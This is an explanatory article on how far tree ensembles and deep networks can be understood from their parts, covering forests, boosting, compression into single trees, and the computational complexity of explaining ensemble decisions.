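# Understanding tree ensembles and deep networks from their parts, and the limits of doing so

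## What does it mean to understand a model by taking it apart?

A machine learning model is a function that turns inputs, such as a patient's test results or the words of a sentence, into an output, such as a diagnosis or the next word. A training procedure fits the function to examples, rather than a person writing it by hand. The result is a large set of numbers with a fixed recipe for combining them. Interpretability research tries to explain what such functions do and why. One of its main strategies is to take the model apart, work out what each piece does, and use that to explain the whole.

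Good test cases are tree ensembles, which are widely used on tables of data, and deep neural networks, which are the dominant models for images and language. Every part of these models is open to inspection and simple enough to check with pencil and paper. But people who read the parts of a large model one by one usually still don't understand what the model does.

### Trees and forests

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each test compares one input with a threshold, the answer selects a branch, and the branch leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Liao (2019), in *Tree-Based Methods*, uses a textbook example that predicts a baseball player's salary from his years in the major leagues and his hits in the previous season. The tree has three leaves:

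- fewer than 4.5 years: $165,174
- at least 4.5 years and fewer than 117.5 hits: $402,834
- at least 4.5 years and at least 117.5 hits: $845,346

Take a player with 7 years and 130 hits. He passes the test on years, then the test on hits, and lands in the $845,346 leaf. Those two tests are his path, and the path doubles as the reason for the prediction. The tree also shows something about players in general: in the first four years, hits make no difference to the prediction at all. (The tree actually works with the logarithm of salary. Each leaf holds the average log salary of the training players who ended up there, and the dollar figures are conversions.)

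An algorithm chooses the tests by trying every input and every cut-point and keeping the split that most reduces the squared error. It then repeats the search inside each resulting group. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each step without considering later splits, because checking every possible tree would take far too long. With nine inputs and 132 players, the same procedure grows a tree of twelve leaves before pruning.

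A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) tests a version that trains each tree on its own random resample of the training data and, at each node, chooses only among a small random group of inputs. For a new case, each tree predicts a class, and the forest picks the class with the most votes. When the output is a number, the forest averages the trees' predictions. Breiman mostly used 100 trees. On a letter-recognition task, the average tree got 19.8% of cases wrong and the forest got 3.5% wrong. Part of that gap exists because the randomness makes each tree worse than one grown to be used alone, but the forest is still more accurate than such a tree.

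Breiman also derived an upper bound on a forest's error:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\bar\rho\,(1 - s^2)}{s^2}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the trees, the average margin by which their votes favour the right class over its nearest rival, and $\bar\rho$ measures how strongly the trees' successes and failures correlate. Breiman considered the bound loose, but it still shows that accuracy comes from trees that are individually decent and go wrong on different cases. The method works best when no tree is representative of the others, which makes it hard to understand the forest by reading individual trees, and Breiman called the forest a "black box".

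Boosting also combines trees, but it trains them in sequence. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, a widely used boosting system, write the finished model as a sum of $K$ trees:

$$\hat y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)$$

Each new tree is the one that most improves the current total. With squared error, that means fitting the residuals, the errors left by the earlier trees. Suppose the sum so far predicts a log salary of 6.0 for a player whose true figure is 6.4. The next tree is fitted to the missing 0.4. Most systems then shrink its contribution, say to a tenth, so the prediction moves to 6.04, leaving a residual of 0.36 for later trees to fit.

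XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* points out that random forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model and differ only in how they are trained. The same software can therefore run both, but the training affects what a reader can learn from a single tree. A tree from a random forest predicts the target on its own, though poorly, whereas the fiftieth boosted tree predicts the error left by the first forty-nine, so its leaf values mean little without them.

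### Neurons, layers and transformers

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which computes a single number, its activation:

$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$'s are the neuron's inputs. Training sets the weights $w$ and the bias $b$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With that function, weights 2 and −1, and bias −1, inputs of 3 and 2 give 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, so the activation is 3. Inputs of 1 and 2 give 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the activation is 0.

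A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs, and a deep network stacks layers so that the activations of one become the inputs of the next. Every layer does the same kind of arithmetic, but the meaning of the inputs changes. In the first layer, $x_1$ might be a patient's blood pressure. In the tenth, it is the activation of a neuron in the ninth, and we can't interpret a weight of 2 on it until we work out what that neuron responds to.

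Modern language models are transformers, a kind of network that handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, whose description of the design has shaped most later work on taking these models apart. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers, which contain neurons, process each token's stream separately. Every head and MLP layer computes its output from the stream and adds that output back in, so the stream at any depth is the token's original encoding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

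A transformer's residual stream is a sum of many contributions, as is the output of a boosted forest. But every tree in the forest operates directly on the original inputs, while the transformer's fortieth layer operates on whatever the previous thirty-nine have put into the stream.

### Switching parts off

Besides reading a component, a researcher can ablate it, which means disabling it and seeing how the output changes. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, its average value, or its value on another input, then runs the rest of the model as usual. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) treat ablation as one of several ways to score each component's contribution to a particular output.

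The score a part gets when it is removed depends on which other parts remain. Suppose a forest of 100 trees votes 80 to 20 that a loan applicant will default. Removing any one tree leaves the verdict unchanged, by at least 79 to 20. Every tree therefore scores zero for its effect on the verdict, even though the trees together determine it. Zhang and colleagues describe the same weakness in methods that remove one input at a time. A known remedy, the Shapley value from game theory, averages the effect of adding a part to every possible subset of the others. The number of subsets doubles with each extra part, so people have to approximate the value for large models.

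### Three senses of transparency

Researchers often call trees interpretable and networks opaque without saying what they mean. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word had no agreed definition and separated three things that "transparent" might mean:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
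- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it converges to a unique solution.

A model can have one of these without the others. Linear models multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, and their training is well understood. But Lipton pointed out that they stop being simulatable when they have too many inputs, and stop being decomposable when the inputs are heavily engineered. A network of five neurons is simulatable, since anyone can work through it in a few minutes, but it may not be decomposable, since its weights may correspond to nothing a person has a word for. Lipton also denied that decision trees are interpretable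 by nature, because a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

Simulatability also has two versions: being able to follow a single prediction and being able to understand the whole model. A tree twenty tests deep can have over a million leaves, but any single prediction takes at most twenty comparisons, so a person could follow each prediction without understanding the tree as a whole.

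In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants worked out the outputs of decision trees, logistic regressions (a type of linear model) and neural networks by hand. Their accuracy on trees fell as the number of operations rose. The researchers found no clear trend for the other two models, and suspected that some participants had not understood those tasks. The study therefore supports a limit on people's ability to simulate trees, but it provides little evidence about the other two models.

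*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) rates a 100-tree random forest low on simulatability because nobody can keep track of so many combined decisions. But each test in the forest is as simple as "fewer than 117.5 hits", so the forest is decomposable by Lipton's wording, provided its inputs are meaningful. It also has some algorithmic transparency, since Breiman proved that its error converges to a limit as the number of trees grows.

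Whether that counts as understanding depends on how strictly we define decomposability. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) adopts Lipton's terms but also requires that a person be able to inspect each part's contribution to the prediction in isolation. A forest does not meet this condition. The test on hits in tree 63 is easy to understand, but its effect on the prediction depends on the tests above it and on the votes of the other ninety-nine trees. A person can therefore know what many parts of a large model mean while knowing very little about what each contributes to a prediction.

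Decomposing a model is supposed to make simulating it unnecessary. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) state in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that analysing a model through its components requires parts that make sense individually, but the user does not need to understand the whole model.

### Parts of the model, or parts of the function

"Decomposition" has a second meaning in this literature, and the two are easy to confuse. Decomposition by component describes the internal machinery: these trees, those neurons, combined in this way. Functional decomposition ignores the machinery and splits the output into a constant, a function of each input alone, a function of each pair of inputs, and so on:

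$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

The terms that involve two or more inputs are interactions, which are joint effects that cannot be obtained by adding up the inputs' separate effects.

The baseball tree is small enough to write out both as components and as a function. Its components are two tests and three leaves. As a function, the predicted log salary is 5.107, plus 0.892 if the player has at least 4.5 years, plus a further 0.741 if he also has at least 117.5 hits. In this form, hits matter only in combination with years, but the split into terms depends on a convention. Functional ANOVA, a standard version, centres each term on its average over the data and would also give hits a separate term.

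A different tree could test hits first and then years on both sides. It would need four leaves, two of them with the same value, and would give every player the same prediction as before. The functional decomposition is the same for both trees, even though their components differ. Describing the function therefore doesn't identify the parts that compute it, and a researcher who wants to repair or remove a particular part needs an account of the components.

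*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) uses "decomposability" for the functional property, whereas Lipton used it to mean that a model's parts have intuitive meanings. According to the survey, a model can be decomposable in the functional sense and still be hard to interpret. Its example is kernel-based models, which split into contributions that few people can make sense of.

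### What stands in the way

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. How well this can work for either forests or networks depends on the answers to three questions.

Each tree in a forest can be read on its own, and the difficulty is in understanding how the trees combine. The parts of a network are often hard to understand even individually, and researchers disagree about why. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by overlapping them. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, instead attributes the difficulty mostly to fixable flaws in early networks and in the tools for studying them.

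The computation needed to trace a model's parts can grow much faster than the model itself, as it does with the subsets in the Shapley calculation. Better algorithms or more computing power can solve this problem in some cases, but may not in others.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had announced a similar turn at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse engineering. Lindsey's reasons include the urgency of present-day safety problems, so the change is weak evidence that full decomposition is impossible. But it does mean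 that the accounts people use will cover only some of a model's parts, and their value depends on how faithfully those parts reproduce what the whole model does.

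## Why can a person read one decision tree but not a forest?

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and random forests an F. Trying to follow "the tangled web that generated a plurality vote from 100 trees" was, he wrote, a Herculean task. He had seen how easily people read a single tree. In the late 1970s he grew a large one on Colorado court records, to find out why criminal cases took so long to reach sentencing, and explained it to a group of the state's judges. One of its splits separated out District N, where delays were longer. Breiman made no comment on it, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." (The judge may have read too much into the split. Breiman also reports that removing a random 2–3% of the training data can produce a quite different tree with almost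 the same error.)

Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and single trees a B. On a breast cancer dataset, a single tree misclassified 5.9% of test cases and a forest misclassified 2.9%.

Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) give a recent example of the same trade-off in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*. They used data from a large US survey to predict household income. A tree with four leaves, which they could write out as four sentences, explained 28% of the variation in incomes outside the training data. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six tests deep, explained 55%, but would take 32,000 sentences to write out the same way.

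### Following one prediction

A single prediction uses only a small part of a random forest. In a forest of 100 trees, each ten tests deep, it takes at most 1,000 comparisons. At five seconds each, a person could finish them in under an hour and a half. *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) calls exploring every tree "complicated, if not impossible", which overstates the difficulty if the aim is only to reproduce one output.

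The bigger problem is that the clerk ends up with 100 paths and a tally of, say, 63 to 37. Each path explains one tree's vote, but the verdict depends on many votes together, and the tally doesn't show which of the 1,000 answers mattered. Suppose a loan applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would have changed the decision. With a single tree, the clerk can look at the other branch, but in the forest the higher income might move the applicant to a different leaf in 40 trees, and the clerk has to go through them all again.

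### What the vote adds

A simple forest shows where the difficulty comes from. It has an odd number $n$ of trees. Tree $i$ tests only the yes/no variable $x_i$ and votes yes if $x_i$ is yes and no otherwise. The forest outputs the majority vote. It has $2n$ leaves, and each tree takes a second to read.

A single tree can give the same output as the forest for every input. With three variables, this tree tests $x_1$ and then $x_2$. If they agree, the vote is settled, and if they differ, $x_3$ determines the result. The tree has 6 leaves, the same as the forest. With 21 variables, the forest has 42 leaves and the smallest equivalent tree has 705,432.

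To derive that number, let $k = (n+1)/2$ be the votes needed to win, and consider an input with exactly $k$ yeses. Changing any one of them to a no would reverse the verdict, so the single tree must test all $k$ of those variables before it can stop at a yes leaf. Now take another input with $k$ yeses on a different set of variables. It can't end at the same leaf, because the path to that leaf requires a yes somewhere the second input has a no. So every choice of $k$ variables out of $n$ needs its own yes leaf. The same argument applies to the no leaves, which gives

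$$\text{leaves} \ge 2\binom{n}{k}$$

A tree that tests the variables in order, and stops as soon as one side has $k$ votes, has exactly this many leaves. Each of its yes leaves has exactly $k$ yeses on its path, and the set of variables with those yeses is different for each leaf. The bound is therefore the minimum. For $n = 21$ and $k = 11$, the minimum is 2 × 352,716 = 705,432 leaves.

| One-test trees in the forest | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest equivalent tree |
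|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 11 | 22 | 924 |
| 21 | 42 | 705,432 |
| 101 | 202 | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

Every path through the 21-variable tree combines between 11 and 21 tests, while each tree in the forest contains only one. The forest combines tests only when its trees vote, so a person reading the trees one at a time will never see the combinations.

Anyone can understand the 21-tree forest, though, once told that it outputs yes when at least 11 of the 21 variables are yes. The equivalent tree is huge because trees are a poor format for expressing majorities. If the forest instead reported the share of yeses, its output would be a sum of 21 one-variable terms with no interactions, yet the equivalent tree would need 2²¹ leaves, or about 2.1 million. The size of the equivalent tree therefore measures how many combinations a reader would face without a better summary. Real forests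 usually don't come with such a summary. Their trees test overlapping inputs at different thresholds and several levels deep, and someone has to look for a summary, for example by extracting a short list of rules.

### Rewriting real forests as single trees

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree with the same output as a given forest at every possible input. It can be used to measure how large that tree gets for forests trained on real data. The name comes from a 1996 proposal by Breiman and Nong Shang, who trained a single tree on artificial data labeled by an ensemble and got a tree that only approximated the ensemble.

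A single tree equivalent to the forest always exists. One way to build it is to attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf then determines the vote of every tree in the forest. The smallest equivalent tree is therefore never deeper than the sum of the trees' depths. But combining ten trees with eight leaves each would produce up to 8¹⁰ leaves, more than a billion, so the task is to find a smaller equivalent tree.

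The algorithm starts by collecting every threshold that the forest uses on each input. Together these thresholds cut the space of possible inputs into a grid of boxes, or cells. No test changes its answer inside a cell, so the forest's output is constant there. If the forest uses $|H_j|$ distinct thresholds on input $j$, and there are $p$ inputs, then

$$\text{number of cells} = \prod_{j=1}^{p} \left(|H_j| + 1\right)$$

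A forest trained on baseball data, with three thresholds on years and four on hits, divides the inputs into a grid of 4 × 5 = 20 cells. With six inputs and nine thresholds on each, the grid has 10⁶ = one million cells.

Vidal and colleagues then use dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and stores the answers for reuse. Here the small versions are regions, meaning rectangular blocks of neighbouring cells. Write $\Phi(R)$ for the smallest depth of a tree that reproduces the forest within region $R$. If every cell in $R$ has the same output, a single leaf will do and $\Phi(R) = 0$. Otherwise the algorithm considers every threshold that cuts $R$ into two parts, $R_1$ and $R_2$:

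$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{cuts}} \left\{ 1 + \max\left(\Phi(R_1), \Phi(R_2)\right) \right\}$$

The million-cell grid contains about 28 billion regions, so the algorithm needs to skip most of them. It can skip some because a region never needs a deeper tree than a larger region that contains it. If the left part of a cut already needs a tree at least as deep as the right part does, moving the cut further right can't make the overall tree shallower, so the algorithm can ignore those cuts.

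Even with these shortcuts, the running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of notoriously difficult search problems. Their proof starts from one of these, 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all $k$ clauses in a list. They turn each clause into a small tree that votes true when the clause holds, and add $k-1$ trees that always vote false, so "true" wins only if all $k$ clause trees vote for it. The smallest equivalent tree is therefore a single leaf marked "false" exactly when no assignment works, and a fast way to find that tree in every case would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The same proof shows that even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard.

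The experiments used small forests of ten trees, each at most three tests deep, on six datasets where a forest clearly beat a single tree. Continuous inputs were first grouped into ten bins. The table shows the number of leaves, averaged over ten training splits. The last column gives the count for the tree of least depth after removing every split that has no training data on one side.

| Dataset | Forest | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
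|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Pima diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

On average, a single tree needs at least 227 leaves to reproduce a 51-leaf forest exactly, or 567 if the tree must be as shallow as possible. But the breast cancer dataset accounts for much of that average. On three of the six datasets, the exact tree with the fewest leaves is smaller than the forest, and for one training split of HTRU2, a forest with at least 36 leaves is equivalent to a tree with three. So the increase in size in the majority example is a worst case, and some real forests are much simpler than they look. The experiments don't show how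 often this is true of the forests people use in practice, which tend to have far more and deeper trees.

The pruned trees are smaller because much of an exact tree describes inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man. The forest produces an output for these inputs too, so an exact copy has to reproduce it. Removing the splits that no training case needed cut the average tree from 567 leaves to 33 and lowered average accuracy on new data only from 80.4% to 80.3%. The pruned tree agrees with the forest on every training case, but it is no longer the same model. Vidal and colleagues report only its accuracy on new cases, and two models can be equally accurate while disagreeing about individuals. On breast cancer, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so some predictions changed.

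Single trees that reproduce a forest exactly remain a niche tool. *PACE* (2026), a paper on compressing ensembles, notes that they can still be very large in practice. In *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024) fix the new tree's depth in advance and accept that it will only approximate the forest.

### Smaller forests with the same output

Most recent work on exact compression keeps the forest and tries to shrink it. In *Free Lunch in the Forest*, Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest subset of trees that, with new weights, makes the same prediction as the full forest on every input. Their method alternates between two programs. The first finds a small subset that matches the full forest on a finite list of points. The second searches the whole input space for a point where the subset and the full forest differ, and adds it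 to the list. Once the second program proves that no such point exists, the subset can replace the full forest exactly.

Most of the tests used AdaBoost, a boosting method in which each tree casts a weighted vote, with trees that each contained a single test. Averaged over 11 datasets, ensembles of 100 trees shrank to 28, and ensembles of 1,000 shrank to 79. On the FICO credit data, ensembles of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 trees all shrank to 18. The data had only 17 yes/no inputs, so only 17 different tests were possible and most of the 1,000 trees had to be repeats. The result is effectively a scorecard. A person can add up the points for 18 answers to see which class wins, and it is always the class the 1,000 trees would choose.

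The method can remove far fewer trees when they are deeper. With trees three tests deep, a fast version of it kept 77% of the trees in random forests of 50, 68% in forests of 100 and 59% in forests of 200. The fast version doesn't always find the smallest subset, but the slower exact version still kept 31 of 50 trees on average. A forest of 31 trees takes less computation to run than one of 50, but it is hardly easier to read.

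Some of those trees may be needed only to match the original forest on inputs that never occur. In *PINE*, Yajima and Matsui (2026) therefore require exact agreement only within a region where data are likely. The user chooses how much of the future data the region should cover, say 95%, and the method uses held-out data to set the region's boundary. The coverage guarantee assumes that future cases resemble past ones. In a demonstration with two inputs, 30 trees shrank to 11 when the outputs had to match everywhere and to 4 when they had to match only near the data. The gain was smaller on 12 real datasets, where compression improved by up to 30%. This is a better-defined compromise than deleting splits that no training case reached, because the user knows where the smaller forest is guaranteed to match the original.

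*Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the individual trees as well. The method merges trees that always give the same output, adds up their weights, and rewrites each remaining tree with as few leaves as possible. This preserves the ensemble's probability estimates as well as its predicted classes. In experiments on AdaBoost ensembles of up to 100 trees, each of depth three, the compressed version kept between 73% and 85% of the leaves on eight of twelve datasets. On COMPAS it kept only 20%, because about three-quarters of the trees were duplicates. On tic-tac-toe positions no two trees were equivalent, but the method still removed 18% of the leaves, all of them redundant within their own trees.

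### No tree has a job of its own

In the loan example, the vote was 80 to 20, so removing any one tree left the verdict unchanged. In the majority forest with 21 trees, a given tree decides the verdict only when the other 20 split ten to ten. If each variable is an independent coin toss, this happens for about 18% of inputs, or 8% with 101 trees. Trees in a useful forest agree more often than coin tosses do. If each variable is yes 70% of the time, a given tree decides the verdict for 3% of inputs with 21 trees, and for about one in 77,000 with 101. Real trees aren't independent, so these numbers are only a guide, but decisive votes should be similarly rare in a large forest. They will also occur in the close cases, which are often the ones people most want explained.

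Training a random forest doesn't assign roles to its trees either. The same procedure builds every tree with different random draws, and replacing any tree with a newly drawn one would have little effect. An individual tree therefore has no purpose of its own, a bit like one respondent in an opinion poll.

Each boosted tree does have a role of sorts, since it corrects the errors of the trees before it, but that doesn't determine how important it is. In one AdaBoost ensemble of 200 trees studied by Emine and colleagues, tree 180 looked minor, with a weight of about 30. After they removed the unnecessary trees and reweighted the rest, its weight was about 1,300. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, but the tree's share of the vote had also grown from small to large, while the ensemble's predictions stayed the same.

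On almost any input, a forest can lose almost any one of its trees without changing its prediction, but the exact method still needed 31 of the 50 trees to reproduce the whole forest.

### Single trees contain unnecessary tests too

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) point out in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that a path through a single tree often includes tests that the prediction doesn't need. They therefore dispute the assumption, made in the comparison so far, that the path is a good explanation of the prediction.

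In the version of the baseball tree that tests hits first, a second-year player with 130 hits passes the test on hits, fails the test on years, and gets a predicted salary of $165,174. His path contains two tests, but the first is irrelevant because a second-year player gets the same prediction however many hits he has.

Testing years first fixes the problem for this tree, but for some functions no order avoids unnecessary tests. In the majority vote of three, an input of yes, no, yes takes three tests, and the no contributes nothing because two yeses are enough. In a majority vote of 21, the longest paths have 21 tests, of which 11 would be enough. Izza and colleagues proved that for some functions, every decision tree has paths in which the unnecessary part is arbitrarily larger than the part that matters. They also found unnecessary tests in trees from several learning algorithms, in trees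 optimised to be as small as possible, and in examples from textbooks.

They conclude that if being interpretable means giving short explanations, decision trees aren't interpretable. That standard is strict, because a path with an unnecessary test is still a correct and sufficient reason for the prediction, and a person can still follow it. But unnecessary tests can do harm. A doctor who reads a path with five symptoms may spend time on three that made no difference to the prediction.

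The unnecessary tests are also easy to remove. A program can drop one test from the path and check whether the remaining tests now allow any leaf with a different prediction. If they don't, it leaves the test out, and then it tries the next one. This takes negligible computing time because the program only has to go through the tree's list of leaves. A forest has no such list. An equivalent one would contain every combination of leaves that an input can reach, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

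## How hard is it to compute an explanation for a forest's decision?

A program can quickly check whether a given subset of the inputs determines a single tree's prediction. No known method does this quickly in every case for a forest, and probably none exists.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed using differences like this to measure interpretability. They pick a question about a decision and study how quickly the time to answer it grows with the size of the model. For that question, one type of model is more interpretable than another if the question falls in an easier complexity class for the first type. Their example is a journal that uses a model to reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for a reason that would have led to rejection whatever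 else the paper contained. The measure doesn't account for the person who reads the answer, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that it is the right definition of interpretability.

### Five questions about one patient

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A forest of three trees predicts heart disease from four inputs:

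- Tree 1 votes yes if the patient has both blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 votes yes if the patient has poor circulation and a weight above 75.
- Tree 3 goes by chest pain if circulation is poor, and by blocked arteries if it is good.

For a patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70, trees 1 and 3 vote yes and tree 2 votes no, so the forest predicts heart disease. Together, the three paths test all four inputs. Most research on the complexity of explanations deals with five questions, or queries, about such a decision.

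Checking a sufficient reason means determining whether certain inputs settle the outcome, whatever values the others take. Here blocked arteries and chest pain do, because they make trees 1 and 3 vote yes regardless of circulation and weight.

*Finding the smallest sufficient reason.* No single input settles the outcome, so the answer is two inputs.

*Finding the smallest change that flips the decision.* One change is enough. Without blocked arteries, trees 1 and 2 both vote no.

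Counting completions means fixing some inputs and counting how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes. With chest pain fixed, and weight treated as either above 75 or not, the other three inputs can be filled in eight ways, five of which give a yes.

*Computing Shapley values.* How much did each input contribute? For input $i$ out of $n$, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

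Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(S)$ is the average output when the inputs in $S$ keep the patient's values and the others vary at random. For example, $v(S) = 5/8$ when $S$ contains only chest pain. If we learn the patient's inputs one at a time in a random order, the Shapley value of input $i$ is the average change in the expected output when we learn $i$.

If the inputs are independent and each value is equally likely, chest pain scores 0.401, blocked arteries 0.318, poor circulation 0.026 and weight −0.057. The scores add up to 0.6875, which is the forest's output for this patient (1) minus its average output over all sixteen possible patients (5/16).

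### How hard the questions are in the worst case

Here, a problem is easy if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check quickly. "Can changing two inputs flip this decision?" is one, since the changed values are the evidence. In coNP, every "no" has such evidence, as when a counterexample shows that a proposed reason isn't sufficient. #P contains the problems of counting the pieces of evidence. The table also uses $\Sigma_2^p$, a class one level above NP. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a forest's decision belongs there because just checking a proposed short reason is a coNP problem.

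A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, combined earlier results with new proofs to compare single models with ensembles that vote:

| Query | One tree | Tree ensemble | One linear model | Linear ensemble |
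|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Smallest change | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

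Even for a single tree, finding the shortest reason for a decision is NP-complete. A program can quickly shorten a reason until no more inputs can be dropped, but the result depends on the order in which it drops them. Finding the shortest reason is easy for a linear model, because a program can rank the inputs by how strongly they push towards the outcome and take them from the top until they guarantee it.

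Counting completions exactly is hard for a linear model only when its weights have many digits. Barceló and colleagues gave a method that counts them quickly when the weights are small whole numbers, and showed that a program can efficiently approximate the count for any weights.

On the first four queries studied, neural networks fall into exactly the same complexity class as tree ensembles, while single trees are easier than either. These classes therefore don't support the common view that forests fall between trees and networks in interpretability. But the classes are coarse, and two problems in the same class can differ enormously in difficulty on the models people use.

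### A forest can contain a logic puzzle

The hardness comes from the vote, which lets a forest encode a logical formula. The construction is the one behind the proof that finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, and it works for explanations too. Huang and Marques-Silva, in *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores*, use this formula as an illustration:

$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3) \land (x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3)$$

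Each clause becomes a tree with three tests, and two more trees always vote 0. The forest outputs 1 only when all three clause trees vote 1, which means the input solves the formula. Each clause rules out one of the eight possible inputs, so five solutions remain.

A formula with three variables has few enough inputs to check by hand, but one with 300 has more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Suppose a forest that represents such a formula outputs 0 for some input. The empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when the forest outputs 0 on every input, which means the formula has no solution. A fast way to check sufficient reasons would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a logical formula has a solution, and a fast way to count completions would also be a fast way to count solutions.

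Making the trees smaller doesn't make a forest's decision easy to explain. The clause trees have only three tests each, but the forest is hard to explain because it has many trees. Bassan and colleagues proved that all five queries remain hard even when every tree is below some constant size.

Reducing the number of trees does help. With $k$ trees of at most $m$ leaves each, there are at most $m^k$ ways to choose one leaf from each tree, and a program can go through them all. For each combination, it checks whether any input could reach all those leaves together and, if so, adds up the votes. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. For a fixed number of trees, four of the five queries therefore take polynomial time. The fifth, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is hard even for one tree.

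Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better for explanation than many shallow ones. But even ten trees with 100 leaves each give 10²⁰ combinations of leaves, and much of a forest's accuracy comes from having far more than ten trees.

Linear models behave quite differently: combining just two of them can make explanation hard. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Suppose the list is 3, 5, 9 and 14, and the target is 17. One linear model outputs yes when the chosen numbers add up to at least 17, and another when they add up to at most 17. If the ensemble requires both, it outputs yes only when the total is exactly 17, as with 3 and 14. Finding an input that gets a yes now means solving subset-sum, which is NP-complete. (Large numbers are essential here too. If they are small, a program can simply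 keep a table of the totals it can reach.)

Combining neural networks creates no such gap. A program can merge several networks into one by adding neurons that count their votes, and the merged network isn't much larger than the originals combined. Explaining an ensemble of networks is therefore in the same complexity class as explaining one network, which is already hard.

### Why TreeSHAP is fast

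Many people compute Shapley values for forests with hundreds of trees every day. This is consistent with the table because the software usually explains the sum of the trees' outputs rather than their vote. When a model's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values, so TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, can process one tree at a time. Its running time is proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, this is about 1.2 million steps per prediction.

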